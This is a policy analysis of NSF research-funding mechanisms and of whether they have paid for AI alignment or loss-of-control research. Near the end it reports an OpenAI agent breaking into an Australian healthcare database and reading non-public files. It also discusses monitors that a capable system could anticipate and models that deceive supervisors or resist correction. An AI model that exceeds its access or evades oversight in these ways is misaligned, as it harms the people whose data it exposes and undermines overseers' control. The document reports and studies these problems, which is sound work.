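NSF tried a looser arrangement in August 2014, when it held a lab with the chip maker Intel in Arlington, Virginia, on the security and privacy of cyber-physical systems. In these systems, software controls physical equipment such as cars, medical devices or power grids. CRA hosted the event with NSF and described it in *NSF and Intel Collaborate, Host Their First Joint Ideas Lab*. The lab offered grants of $500,000 to $3 million.

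The week followed the usual pattern, and participants often changed groups. By the second day, most had abandoned the problems they came to solve and worried that they had nothing to replace them. The mentors included the executive director of the American Anthropological Association, who argued that research on technology needs substantive input from social scientists. Jesse Walker, a security specialist at Intel and one of the funders, also wanted the projects to address the technology's social, economic and legal effects.

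At some earlier labs, the funders had announced grants on the last day. The Arlington participants instead went home with draft proposals and feedback, and had to enter a competition that was open to anyone, including people who had not attended, until 28 October.

This was fairer to people who couldn't get away for a week. It also gave participants less reason to come, since they were helping to develop ideas in front of possible competitors with no funding reserved for them. They still had an advantage, because they had spent five days hearing what the funders thought.

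The open competition also offered a rare chance to test the format. Attendees and non-attendees were applying for the same money on the same topic, so NSF could have asked reviewers to rate both sets of proposals for originality and quality without knowing who had attended. Any difference would have partly reflected how attendees were chosen, because the organisers, advised by Knowinnovation, had picked people who seemed likely to collaborate well. The comparison would still have been better evidence than anything available now, but NSF does not seem to have published one.

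### Do the workshops produce better research?

No published study seems to compare Ideas Labs or sandpits with ordinary grants. More broadly, the National Academies' *Experimental Approaches to Improving Research Funding Programs* (2024) noted that until recently researchers had done little empirical work on how funding mechanisms affect discoveries. Most of what is known about Ideas Labs comes from people who organised, paid for or attended them.

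Freeland's assessment is the most thorough account of an NSF Ideas Lab. Between January and August 2018, his team held a 24-hour feedback workshop for 12 people and then interviewed others. They heard from all six program officers but only nine of the 29 participants. Participants who won grants or enjoyed the lab were probably more willing to talk, so the views collected may be too favourable. Freeland was also close to the event because he held the NSF grant that paid for the scientists to attend, and an extension of that grant paid for the assessment.

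The people Freeland heard from overwhelmingly agreed that the lab had produced original projects that ordinary funding was unlikely to have produced. Program officers called some of the projects radically new. But the officers had chosen the projects themselves, and Freeland did not ask outside experts to compare them with other research on the origin of life. NSF could commission a blind comparison like the one Abt Associates made for INSPIRE, but it would have to pool projects from many Ideas Labs to get a large enough sample.

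One anecdote comes closer to comparing the two kinds of review. A proposal from the 2016 lab was not ready in time for its funding round, so it went through traditional review instead. One of the organisers recalled that the reviewers criticised it for taking chances and presenting a bold new theory, which is what the lab had encouraged. This suggests that the mentors and an ordinary panel had different standards. It doesn't show whose were better, and the late proposal may have been weaker than the others.

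The evidence on whether Ideas Labs create lasting teams is mixed. Participants most often named new colleagues, rather than money, as the main benefit, and some expected to keep working together after their grants ended. Others felt that the organisers had built a community and then let it fade. Nobody told the whole group which projects had won. One participant compared the lab to a teenage summer romance, because people soon return to their usual colleagues and habits. Freeland collected these views 6 to 12 months after the grants were paid out. That was too early to count papers or discoveries, and he did not report any.

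Ideas Labs rely on diverse teams to produce breakthroughs, but nobody has checked whether this works. The SGER successes more often came from one researcher borrowing another discipline's methods, which gives some reason to doubt that a diverse team is the best way to get a breakthrough, though SGERs were too small to support large teams.

NSF could use a lottery to test fairly cheaply whether an Ideas Lab leads people to work across disciplines. Suppose a selection panel found 60 suitable applicants for 30 places. NSF could draw the participants at random and, three years later, compare how many people in each group of 30 had begun working with someone from another discipline. If the workshop raised that share from 20% to 50%, a single lab would have about a 70% chance of detecting the difference, and two labs would have more than a 90% chance. The real chances would be somewhat lower, because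 participants in the same lab influence each other. A lottery would also be fair to applicants, since a panel can't reliably tell the 30th-best two-page application from the 31st. Finding out whether the research was better would take many more labs and more years.

### Pressure, rivalry and the people who stay at home

Participants compete with the people whose ideas they are helping to improve. CRA concedes that this is "a bit awkward". A mentor at the 2016 lab was less worried, arguing that once NSF has chosen the participants, success depends on building a strong coalition rather than beating individuals. The rules ease this competition somewhat, because program officers may invite every team to submit a proposal, but participants know that the budget is still limited.

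Many participants joined several teams in case one project failed. Eight of the 21 scientists named in the 2016 awards were on more than one winning project, and two were on three. According to Freeland, some people ended up in more groups than they wanted, spread themselves too thinly, and pushed less established colleagues to lead projects before those colleagues felt ready. One person led a proposal that was entirely someone else's idea. For the 2024 protein lab, NSF let each person lead or co-lead only one proposal but join any number in a lesser role.

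Others lost their places altogether, including one participant who worked on a project all week and then found, when the proposal appeared, that the team had dropped them. A woman reported that two men constantly talked over her and showed no interest in what she had to offer. Participants also said that established or forceful people took over some projects towards the end. Researchers in ordinary review can at least write down an idea without interruption, while those at a lab first have to keep others interested in it through a week of conversation and accept that someone else may take it over.

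Facilitators can reduce these problems, and participants in 2016 generally credited them with doing so. A self-described shy participant in the Atlanta lab said the process drew out people's ideas comfortably. But facilitators also use pressure deliberately. One told Freeland that creating difficulty was the job if a good outcome required it. Several people described the week as emotionally exhausting, and one participant stood up in front of everyone and said they felt overwhelmed and behind. Tired people who badly want to belong to a team may agree to a project because the group likes it, and a mentor watching from outside could easily mistake that agreement for consensus.

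Choosing agreeable people can leave a group short of expertise. One participant thought the 2016 group was drawn from the friendliest people in the field, and several were glad that no eminent scientists with fixed views had come. But some participants and organisers noticed that the group lacked knowledge of the field's history and of work that other grants already supported. Eminent experts, even dogmatic ones, could have told a team that somebody had already tried its idea.

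Some people can't attend an Ideas Lab. Applicants to the protein lab had to say that they could attend for all five days, or explain why not. NSF paid for travel, lodging and meals, but participants covered any incidental costs. A parent of young children, someone who cares for a sick relative, or a lecturer with classes every day would find attending much harder than writing a proposal at home. The 2016 lab was in September, during term time, at a hotel two hours from the nearest airports. NSF asks organisers applying for conference grants to describe plans to help attendees with child care, but its rules for Ideas Labs contain no similar requirement. People with disabilities or chronic illness may also struggle with long, intense days, and feedback from participants would not show their absence.

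The 44 scientists, mentors, facilitators and program officers at the 2016 lab also spent a combined total of about 220 working days there, roughly one person's working year, before anyone had written a full proposal. That may be reasonable for $8.9 million in grants, but it would be hard to justify for projects the size of an EAGER.

### The most recent labs

NSF used the format often in the winter of 2023 to 2024. It issued an *Ideas Lab* call to build research capacity at historically Black colleges and universities. It also planned a lab on personalised engineering education for the last week of February 2024, according to *Funding Opportunity*, a notice from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES). That month it published another *Ideas Lab* (2024) call, on reducing delays in wireless networks.

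The protein design lab, which NSF scheduled for 10 to 14 June 2024, appears to be the last one it ran. It was much larger than the 2016 lab, with up to $40 million available. NSF awarded nearly $32 million to five teams, an average of about $6.4 million each. Companies lead three of the projects and universities lead two. One team is designing enzymes to make an ingredient of paint and Plexiglas, and another is developing bacteria that produce recyclable plastics.

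NSF announced these awards on 7 August 2025, according to National Law Review's *NSF Announces Nearly $32 Million Investment to Accelerate AI-Driven Approaches* (2025). That was almost 14 months after the workshop and more than 15 months after applications closed. The money may have reached the teams earlier, but an Ideas Lab is not a quick way to get a grant. The intensive week only helps teams devise projects faster, which is a small part of the total time.

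The National Center for Atmospheric Research, which NSF funds but does not run, has since introduced a shorter version. In *Seeking NSF NCAR researchers for Innovators Ideas Lab*, Ramos Valle (2025) invited the centre's staff to a two-day workshop to develop proposals with university faculty. The workshop replaced the letters of intent that applicants had previously submitted. Two days away from home would exclude fewer people than five, but groups at the Atlanta lab had often not formed by the end of the second day.

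## What did the Convergence Accelerator change, and what became of it?

NSF started the Convergence Accelerator in 2019 to turn basic research into things people could use. Teams got up to $750,000 each and nine months to develop an idea, compared with a week in an Ideas Lab, and then competed for awards of up to $5 million. The program no longer makes new awards, and there seems to be no independent study of what its projects achieved.

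### Two rounds of competition

NSF chose the topics before it chose the teams. According to NSF's *Convergence Accelerator Program Model*, the agency asked the public for topics, paid for workshops to develop the promising ones, and then invited proposals each year on a few of them, which it called tracks. A topic had to matter to society on a large scale, need several disciplines and build on existing foundational research.

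NSF made the first 43 awards in 2019, for projects on data and on the future of work, according to its *December 2-5, 2019 Post-Training and Coaching Online Satisfaction Survey*. In the last cohort, 46 teams began Phase 1 in February 2024, working on chemical sensing, water supply, and designs inspired by living things. They shared about $30 million (NSF, 2025), or roughly $650,000 each.

Phase 1 was partly a course in which teams had to find people who might use their work, ask them what they needed, and test rough prototypes on them. They also practised pitching throughout. NSF's *Sample Curriculum Schedule* (2021) put the first pitch in late October 2021 and a session on managing disagreement three weeks later. Phase 2 proposals were due the following May, with formal pitches to follow in June. IDEO, a design company that NSF hired to help teach, describes improvisation classes, magic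 shows and ghost tours of San Francisco in *Faster Science*. The outings were meant to teach storytelling and make researchers comfortable being wrong in front of each other.

Only Phase 1 teams could apply for Phase 2, which lasted two years. NSF funded it through cooperative agreements, which involve the agency more closely in a project than an ordinary grant does. Teams were supposed to share expertise and resources while competing for Phase 2 funding, which NSF called "coopetition". Ideas Lab participants have the same conflict of interest, but for only five days.

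NSF's description of the program does not include the overall share of teams that advanced to Phase 2. In the track on trust in online communication, six of 12 did, according to The Federalist's *After Trump's Election, Several NSF-Funded Censorship Tools Go Missing* (2025), which takes the numbers from a congressional committee. Other tracks may have been more selective. IDEO counts 164 trained teams but only $200 million in federal support, and if half of those teams had won $5 million each, Phase 2 alone would have cost $410 million. But IDEO's total may not include all the Phase 2 money, and some teams may not yet have reached Phase 2 when IDEO counted them.

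### How much risk did NSF take?

Unlike EAGER and RAISE, the Convergence Accelerator added a stage of review, so a team had to win one competition to enter and another to continue. In the second, NSF could judge what the team had done with nine months of funding as well as what it promised. NSF does not explain in its program description who judged the pitches.

Judging teams twice limits the cost of backing the wrong ones. At the maximum award sizes, 12 Phase 1 teams and six Phase 2 teams cost $39 million, whereas giving all 12 teams $5 million at the start would have cost $60 million. But nine months is a short time to show progress, so a team with a difficult idea could easily lose to one with a simple idea and a working prototype.

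NSF's *Annual Evaluation Plan FY 2022* (2021) described the projects as "exploratory, high-risk" and, in the same passage, said that the training prepared teams to produce "investment-ready deliverables". These aims are hard to combine. NSF expected a team to finish Phase 2, after 33 months of funded work, with something that met a national-scale need and could continue without NSF's money. Nanopore sequencing, by comparison, took about 25 years to get from a notebook sketch to a portable device. Convergence Accelerator projects were more often at risk of producing something nobody would adopt than of failing scientifically.

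NSF also wanted leaders from outside universities, so it ran a parallel competition for the 2022 cohort to attract more proposals from them. An earlier version of this route allowed companies to include a profit in their budgets (NSF, 2022). This was a bigger departure from NSF's usual practice than the pitch was. NSF promised to "disrupt the usual way of NSF business" in slides reproduced in *Building Resilience to Climate Driven Extreme Events with Computing Innovations* (2023).

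### What NSF measured

In March 2021 NSF planned to evaluate the training by surveying participants before and after the course and comparing the scores of their Phase 1 proposals with those of their Phase 2 proposals and pitches. The plan had no comparison group, and most teams would write a better proposal after nine months of paid work even without the course. NSF also expected few people to answer the surveys and hoped to make participation a condition of the award. A year later, NSF's *Annual Evaluation Plan FY 2023* (2022) included the same study, which had still not begun.

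NSF marked the evaluation "completed" in its *Annual Evaluation and Evidence Plan FY 2025* (2024), but it had only described the teams from 2019 to 2021. It reported no finding on whether the training worked.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of people on a team | 14 | 50 |
| Average number of institutions | 3 | 5 |
| Projects not led by a university or college | 9% | 28% |

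NSF considered the growth in team size compatible with teams finding new partners during Phase 1. But a team with nearly seven times as much money can also afford more people, and NSF may have preferred teams that were already large. The extra money and NSF's selection could also explain the change in who led the projects.

Although the Convergence Accelerator was built around partnerships, many Phase 2 teams had neither a company nor a nonprofit as a partner. In Phase 1, 48% of proposals had at least one partner from outside academia. In Phase 2, 57% had a company, 38% had a nonprofit and 37% had both, so about 42% had neither.

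None of these numbers show whether anyone used the products. NSF announced a monitoring plan in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2022), but in early 2024 it was still designing measures of product development and of whether projects could support themselves.

The remaining evidence comes from contractors. The TDI Center taught teamwork to the grantees, and its *Team Science Curriculum and Facilitation* quotes a former program director as saying that teams that took the center's principles to heart were among the most successful. Even if he is right, the training may not explain their success, because well-run teams may have been more willing to follow the advice.

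### AI and the dispute over Track F

Baru, Campbell and colleagues (2022), who included NSF staff from the program, wrote that AI played an essential role in almost every track and project funded in 2019 and 2020. They were describing AI as a method for solving other problems, so their statement does not show that the projects were alignment research.

Track F, "Trust and Authenticity in Communication Systems", which NSF introduced in 2021, was the track that caused trouble. According to LegiList, a site that summarises bills, its projects developed ways to prevent or reduce the manipulation of communication systems, including manipulation through misinformation. In February 2024 the House Judiciary Committee and its subcommittee on the "weaponization" of government accused NSF of funding "AI-powered censorship and propaganda tools", in a report quoted by The College Fix's *NSF paid universities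 to develop AI censorship tools for social media*. They said governments and technology companies could use the tools to restrict some viewpoints and promote others.

The investigators said the awards totaled nearly $40 million, The Washington Times (2024) reported. That matches the $39 million that 12 Phase 1 and six Phase 2 awards would cost at the maximum sizes. One of their examples was WiseDex, a University of Michigan tool that they said would let technology companies hand responsibility for censorship to someone else. Michigan received $750,000 for it, the Phase 1 maximum, so WiseDex probably did not reach Phase 2.

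NSF's reply comes second-hand from a critic, Katelynn Richardson. Quoted by The Dakotan (2024), she said that NSF "swears it does not engage in censorship" or partner directly with social media platforms, but she still found it troubling that taxpayers were paying for projects that did. NSF was answering a charge about its own conduct, while critics also worried about what companies would do with the tools. That worry could be reasonable even if NSF's denial was true.

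The program's design made it harder for NSF to distance itself from content moderation. A Convergence Accelerator team had to find users for its work, whereas a researcher with an ordinary grant can study misinformation and publish a paper. The obvious users of a tool that detects false posts are the platforms that can remove them. But the platform would still decide whether to remove a post, and it could also use the tool to add context or a correction.

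Some of the work critics objected to was also far from censorship. In a letter reproduced in Vote Smart's *Sen. Cruz Demands Answers on Taxpayer-Funded Censorship*, Senator Ted Cruz questioned an award to George Washington University of $5 million, the size of a Phase 2 award. The project's own description said it would support journalists and other experts facing online abuse.

The committee also accused NSF of hiding its actions. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, the committee found an email in which Michael Pozmantier, who managed Track F, proposed taking videos about the projects off YouTube after the foundation's own critical coverage. The email suggests that he wanted less attention, but it is not evidence that the tools censored anyone.

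### What became of the Track F awards

In April 2025 NSF began terminating grants that did not fit its priorities, including grants for research on misinformation (The New York Times, *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards*, 2025). NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, said the agency would no longer support research against misinformation "that could be used to infringe on" Americans' protected speech (Nextgov, *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education*, 2025). The cancelled work included a tool for detecting fabricated videos and a psychologist's study of how repetition makes lies more believable (Myers, *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation*, 2025). One researcher whose team lost grants replied that it was no surprise for an administration that had risen to power on propaganda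 to stop people studying it. This accusation about motives does not address how platforms would use the research.

It is not clear whether the terminated awards included any from Track F. The 2021 cohort pitched for Phase 2 in the summer of 2022, so two-year awards that began that autumn would have ended in late 2024 unless NSF extended them. The Federalist reported in April 2025 that several of the tools had gone offline since Donald Trump's election and treated this as suspicious, but websites often disappear when a grant ends. If that happened here, the projects missed one of the program's main aims, which was for them to become self-supporting. A bill in Congress, H.R. 1233, would forbid federal funding for Track F.

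### From ten regions to the inactive list

In April 2024, two months after the committee's report, NSF announced that the Convergence Accelerator would grow from one national program into ten regional ones over three years. Each region would have a lead organisation called an anchor. NSF scheduled the first events for Minneapolis, Omaha and Chicago that May and the last for Nevada and eastern California in the winter of 2027.

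The expansion stopped early. The TDI Center dates the program's "conclusion" to 2024, the year NSF announced the expansion. NSF's call required the 46 teams that had started in February 2024 to submit Phase 2 proposals by 26 September, but it is unclear whether any of them advanced. An end-of-year letter from the directorate that had run the Convergence Accelerator promoted several newer programs but did not mention it (NSF, 2025). NSF now lists the program among "legacy programs" that are "either inactive or no longer making new awards".

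NSF gives no reason in that list. The dispute over Track F may have contributed, but NSF announced the expansion after the committee published its accusations, so the report did not immediately deter the agency. The list also includes programs on open-source software and a prize for classroom technology, which suggests a wider change of priorities.

### The Tech Accelerators

NSF launched a similar program, the Tech Accelerators, in May 2026. Several of the same people run it, including Douglas Maughan, who headed the Convergence Accelerator. The main difference is that NSF will no longer choose the research teams. It will select one organisation for each of four topics (agriculture, materials, oceans and scientific instruments), and that organisation will call for proposals, manage their review and fund the winners.

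| | Convergence Accelerator | Tech Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the teams | NSF | The lead organisation for each topic |
| First stage | Up to $750,000 for nine months | Up to $500,000 for up to 12 months |
| Second stage | Up to $5 million for two years | Up to $5 million for up to two years |
| Third stage | None | Up to $10 million for up to three years, with substantial non-federal money |
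| Where a team can enter | Phase 1 only | The stage that suits the technology |

The lead organisations resemble the regional anchors of the abandoned expansion, except that each covers a subject instead of a region. To find them, NSF (2026) asked for written responses by 14 July 2026 and said it would invite proposals only from organisations that had responded. NSF will provide the research money, pay the organisations' running costs, and oversee and evaluate their work.

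This departs further from ordinary merit review than EAGER does. An EAGER applicant has to persuade a program officer, a government employee with no financial stake in the idea. A lead organisation may be a business incubator or an investment firm, which would know the market better but have its own partners and interests. How far those interests influence its choices will depend largely on the conflict-of-interest rules NSF writes into the contracts.

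The new program also leaves less room for untested ideas. NSF wants patents, licences, new companies and pilot projects, and says that these "replace traditional research outputs" such as publications. It left AI out of the first topics because it is looking for fields that investors neglect. More than 80% of venture capital in 2025 went to AI and quantum technology, according to NSF figures in GovCIO Media & Research's *NSF's Tech Accelerators Aim to Bridge the 'Valley of Death'*.

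NSF's slides illustrate the model with past technologies it might have helped. One is graphene, a very thin, strong form of carbon that has been slow to reach the market. Another is Argo, a worldwide network of floating ocean sensors, which NSF thinks a market-led approach could have made more useful to the economy and national security. These examples are guesses about what might have happened. Results from the Convergence Accelerator's Phase 2 projects would be better evidence, because the new program's second stage is nearly the same as Phase 2.

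The timetable is also tight. NSF plans to fund each lead organisation for up to six years, with possible extensions. A team that went through all three stages at full length would need all six years, leaving no time to choose the teams or review them between stages.

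## Have these mechanisms paid for AI alignment or loss-of-control research?

EAGER has funded research on AI security, deepfakes and the social effects of AI, and at least one attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the broad abilities of a human mind. No EAGER award seems to have had the stated aim of addressing loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily correct or stop them. NSF has funded work closer to that problem, and to AI alignment generally, through ordinary grants.

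### What the search covered

The evidence on EAGER comes from about 11 web searches in autumn 2026, which found eight relevant awards. The searches mostly returned other websites' copies of NSF's records and did not use Award Search, NSF's own database. NSF made 2,024 EAGER awards in fiscal years 2017 to 2021 alone, so there could easily be others on AI safety.

The searches did not cover RAISE, Ideas Lab or Convergence Accelerator awards, so it is unknown whether any of them funded alignment research. NSF chose the topics for the Ideas Labs and the Convergence Accelerator, and alignment was not among the better-known ones. The closest were the 2014 Ideas Lab with Intel, on the security of computer-controlled equipment, and the Convergence Accelerator's Track F, on trust in online communication. A team could still have studied alignment under another topic. RAISE applicants usually choose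 their own subjects, so NSF's topics are little guide to what RAISE funded.

A fuller check of EAGER would be quick, because the awards are easy to find by the prefix their titles share. NSF's computing directorate, CISE, made 59 EAGER awards in fiscal year 2021, and one person could read that many abstracts in a day or two. Reading the abstracts would be better than searching for words such as "oversight" or "deception", since researchers can describe the same work in other terms.

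### What the EAGER awards were for

The award that sounds most relevant went to the National Academy of Sciences, which received $250,000 for one year starting in September 2025 to hold a workshop and publish a paper on AI security. According to the abstract, in NSF's *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence*, the project would assess threats to AI systems and risks from their use, then set out a research agenda. The abstract does not mention loss of control. The risks from use could include it, but the workshop was part of a forum on cyber resilience, so the participants probably paid more attention to human attackers than to AI systems that misbehave on their own.

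The workshop was also an odd use of EAGER, which is meant for untested ideas that might transform a field. Reviewing known threats is useful, but it hardly fits that description. The program officer may have chosen EAGER because it was convenient.

Other awards also treat people as the threat. Virginia Tech received $300,000 to classify dangers to AI research, including data breaches, stolen intellectual property and foreign interference, according to NSF's *Securing AI Research*. A historian received $299,990 for the project described in Columbia University's *Using Large Language Models to Model Threats to Sensitive Information*. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications is studying how to detect attacks on supercomputers that look like routine maintenance or accidental failures, according to its *Unmasking HPC Abuse*. That project might incidentally help with loss of control,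 because a method that finds a disguised intruder might also find an AI agent running unauthorised jobs.

Two older awards combined research with education. In one, the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) and the University of Illinois applied AI to cybersecurity problems and explored how to limit attacks on AI systems, according to UMBC's *AI and Cybersecurity*. The other was for a study of how vulnerable students and teachers are to deepfakes, which Doss, Tucker and Bush describe in *Safeguarding STEM Education and Scientific Knowledge*.

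The award for building AGI, "A Playground and Proposal for Growing an AGI", went to researchers at Brandeis University and Boston College. Krishnaswamy (2020), a collaborator on the project, says in the post *Some Grant News* that they planned to combine logical reasoning, learning through interaction, and neural networks, using each for the problems it handles best. The award probably came from the NSF 2026 Idea Machine, since its themes included creating AGI and NSF announced its EAGER awards in the same month as the post. If so, NSF has used EAGER to seek bold ideas about creating AGI, but there is no sign that it has done the same for controlling AGI.

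| Stated aim | EAGER award | Year | Amount | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | None found | – | – | – |
| Alignment in a broad sense | Trade-offs in Machine Learning Algorithms (Minnesota) | 2019 | – | Explaining and negotiating the trade-offs that algorithms make |
| General safety, security or ethics | Safeguarding STEM Education (RAND, Carnegie Mellon, Challenger Center) | 2020 | – | Measuring vulnerability to deepfakes |
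| General safety, security or ethics | AI and Cybersecurity (UMBC, Illinois) | 2021 | – | AI for cybersecurity, attacks on AI, and teaching |
| General safety, security or ethics | Securing Artificial Intelligence (National Academy of Sciences) | 2025 | $250,000 | A workshop and research agenda |
| General safety, security or ethics | Securing AI Research (Virginia Tech) | 2025 | $300,000 | Classifying threats to AI research |
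| General safety, security or ethics | Unmasking HPC Abuse (NCSA) | 2025 | – | Detecting attacks on supercomputers |
| General safety, security or ethics | Threats to Sensitive Information (Columbia) | – | $299,990 | Modelling threats with language models |
| Building AI | Growing an AGI (Brandeis, Boston College) | 2020 | – | Designing a general intelligence |

Dashes mark figures that the searches did not find, and some of the years are estimates from award numbers or funding codes.

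### The 2018 call on AI and society

The Minnesota award came from the only themed EAGER call that clearly allowed for alignment research. In November 2018, NSF and the Partnership on AI, a group of technology companies, nonprofits and academics, invited proposals on the social challenges of AI. They expected to fund up to 15 EAGERs of up to $300,000 each, according to NSF's *EArly-concept Grants for Exploratory Research on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Society* (2018). The maximum total, $4.5 million, matches the pool the Partnership on AI announced.

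The first of the seven topics was "safety, robustness, and accountability of AI systems". The others included bias, privacy, transparency and the economic effects of AI. If NSF had divided 15 awards evenly among the topics, about two would have gone to the first, and some of those would probably have dealt with accountability rather than safety.

NSF gave priority to teams that combined computer science with the social sciences. This would have suited a study of how people supervise AI systems, but it would have put a computer scientist with a purely technical idea for preventing a model from pursuing the wrong goal at a disadvantage. Applicants also had less than eight weeks to send a one-page summary, which left little time to find a partner in another discipline.

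The award to Minnesota appears in the University of Minnesota's *Capture, Explain and Negotiate the Inherent Trade-offs in Machine Learning Algorithms*. The title suggests research on how people can see and settle the trade-offs an algorithm makes, such as between accuracy and fairness. Deciding what an algorithm should aim for is part of alignment in a broad sense, but it could equally count as AI ethics.

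The call also shows that NSF can take money from an outside group and still make all the decisions. The Partnership's members had no advantage in the competition. A philanthropist concerned about loss of control of AI could offer to share the cost of EAGERs on the same terms.

NSF has since used themed calls for other AI subjects. In April 2020 it invited EAGER proposals on cybersecurity education and AI, and in *Advancing education for the future AI workforce (EducateAI)* it set a March 2024 deadline for EAGER proposals on teaching AI. Neither call was about alignment.

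### After the incidents of 2026

The NSF is funding a new $500,000 project at the University of Texas at San Antonio. Texas Public Radio's *New funding supports AI safety research and training at UT San Antonio* (2026) presents it as part of the response to AI agents that caused harm by acting on their own in the summer of 2026. In one case, according to the station, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian national healthcare database and read files that were not public.

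The project teaches students to find security flaws in code written by AI. In eight labs, they will carry out attacks and defences in isolated software environments. The university expects to reach about 1,000 students a year. This could make AI-written software safer, but it wouldn't stop an agent that breaks into a database. The award is too large to be an EAGER. The university probably applied before the summer, given how long NSF takes to decide.

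NSF does not appear to have issued a call on loss of control between the incidents and early October. On 17 August it announced 12 funding opportunities worth more than $1.5 billion in total, in fields from biology to computing. MeriTalk's *NSF Opens $1.5B Foundational-Research Portfolio* describes AI mainly as a tool for doing science and does not mention AI safety. A spokesperson said the money depended on what Congress provides, according to FedScoop's *NSF offers $1.5 billion in foundational research funding*.

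The announcement may still help alignment researchers indirectly. NSF encouraged greater use of its existing short-term grants, presumably including EAGER, to test promising ideas quickly. It is also trying out ways to spot unconventional proposals that a consensus-seeking panel might reject. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued for a mix of "fast, exploratory grants" and longer ones. A program officer who wants to fund an unconventional idea about controlling AI therefore has some political support for using EAGER, even if not for funding that subject.

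NSF also opened a competition on AI for physical systems, such as robots and swarms of machines, under its X-Labs initiative. Teams can receive up to $1.5 million to plan, and successful teams can receive up to $50 million a year, 125 times the EAGER limit. But ExecutiveGov's *NSF Opens X-Labs AI for Physical Systems Proposal Call* mentions no safety topic, and NSF wants platforms that many applications can use. A team might study how to keep a swarm under human control as part of such a platform, but a proposal only about control would probably not qualify. NSF has announced two more topics for later.

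Researchers who want to study an incident could ask for a RAPID award to collect an agent's activity logs before they disappear, if the company or the victim agreed to share them. They would not necessarily need a new call for proposals.

### Ordinary grants came closer

NSF's most direct investment in AI safety was Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a program for research on systems that contain machine learning. NSF ran it with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that has long funded work on AI risk, and a related foundation, Good Ventures. They planned to spend $20 million over two years, according to NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four.

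The call's list of behaviours that developers had to prevent included "competently achieving unintended objectives", a central problem of alignment in which a capable system pursues the wrong goal. The call also invited research on monitoring systems for unexpected behaviour and on examining a model's internal logic for problems that external tests would miss. It excluded research on defending systems against attackers, the subject of most of the EAGER awards.

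Applicants had to define safety precisely for their system, list the conditions under which it would hold, and explain how they would test it. This is easier for a robot that must stay out of certain areas than for a language model, because nobody can list everything a language model should not do. That may be why most of the 11 projects in the first round were about robots, vehicles, power grids or general methods of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

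NSF described two of the 11 projects as dealing with generative AI. A Harvard project on "near and long term" safety aimed to develop mathematical assurances that AI systems would behave as intended. A project at the University of California, Los Angeles and the University of Illinois aimed to test whether AI programs behave safely in different scenarios and to align them with human values. The Harvard project comes closest to loss-of-control research because it covers long-term safety and plans checks and fail-safes.

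The relevance of the other nine projects to advanced AI depends on whether their methods will work on much more capable systems. Princeton's project would monitor a robot and intervene when it does something unsafe, which is a form of oversight. But a monitor that works on a household robot might fail on a system that can predict what the monitor will detect.

The first round cost $10.9 million, or about $990,000 per project on average. The three EAGER awards with known amounts total about $850,000, less than the average for one of these projects. Adams (2024) reported in *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* that a team at Illinois won $800,000 in the program's second year to monitor, improve and certify the safety of large AI models. The last deadline was in January 2024, and NSF has archived the call.

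NSF's standing programs also fund alignment research. The clearest example is a University of Massachusetts Amherst project on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's choices between pairs of outputs. The method assumes that a choice reveals what a person wants, but people make mistakes and may not understand what they are judging. The project aims to find out what the choices mean and use the answer to improve AI systems, according to NSF's *Characterizing the Meaning of Human Preferences for AI Alignment*. The Robust Intelligence program, which helped fund the project, also supported the EAGER on growing an AGI.

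Several researchers have won CAREER awards, NSF's five-year grants for early-career faculty. One is studying what happens when users disagree about how an AI system should behave (NSF's *Responsiveness to Heterogeneous Preferences in AI Alignment and Deployment*). Another, at Brown University, is developing ways to identify what different people want and account for those differences when training a model, according to NSF. A project at Carnegie Mellon examines risks in autonomous systems that work with people, including that a controller will encourage people to exploit it (NSF's *Safety, Human-(mis)alignment, and Interaction-awareness in Control*).

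NSF has also funded researchers who study what happens inside models. Ziyu Yao's CAREER award pays for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, according to George Mason University's *NSF CAREER award allows researcher to look under AI’s hood* (2026). NSF gave Northeastern University $9 million to build the National Deep Inference Fabric, a platform on which academics can inspect the internal computations of large models.

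| Ordinary award | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| National Deep Inference Fabric (Northeastern) | $9,000,000 | Access to the inside of large models |
| Safe Foundation Models (Illinois) | $800,000 | Monitoring and certifying large models |
| CAREER (George Mason) | $674,100 | Interpretability |
| Human Preferences for AI Alignment (Massachusetts Amherst) | $599,969 | What people's choices reveal |
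| CAREER on differing preferences | $598,252 | Users who want different things |
| CAREER (Carnegie Mellon) | $500,000 | Safety and misalignment in control systems |
| CAREER (Brown) | $442,685 | Inferring what people want |

These grants weaken the argument that alignment researchers need to avoid outside reviewers. A proposal with "AI alignment" in its title can pass ordinary review and win more money than an EAGER would provide. But most of the funded projects study established problems with established methods, and none is mainly about models that deceive their supervisors or resist correction. NSF may have received few proposals on those topics, or panels may have rejected them. It is hard to tell which, because NSF does not publish the proposals it declines.

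### Why is there so little on loss of control?

The simplest explanation is that awards exist and the searches missed them. If the gap is real, a shortage of interested researchers is probably not the main reason. The UK government's AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions for the first round of its Alignment Project, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It funded 60, including projects led by academics at Yale, MIT and Stanford.

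Fewer than 8% of the applicants succeeded, compared with 19% for all NSF proposals in fiscal year 2025. The first round left more than 700 proposals unfunded. Many were presumably weak or came from outside the United States, but some of the American ones could have made good EAGER proposals. Those applicants may not have known about EAGER or may have thought that NSF wouldn't be interested.

Program officers who lack the relevant expertise may be a bigger obstacle. CISE clearly has some staff who know the field, because it listed four program officers from three divisions as contacts for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. But for an EAGER, one officer has to judge without a panel whether, for example, a test for hidden goals is new or a company has already tried it. Much of this research appears first in company reports and blog posts, which an officer with a broad portfolio may not follow. NSF's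 recent staff losses have probably made this harder.

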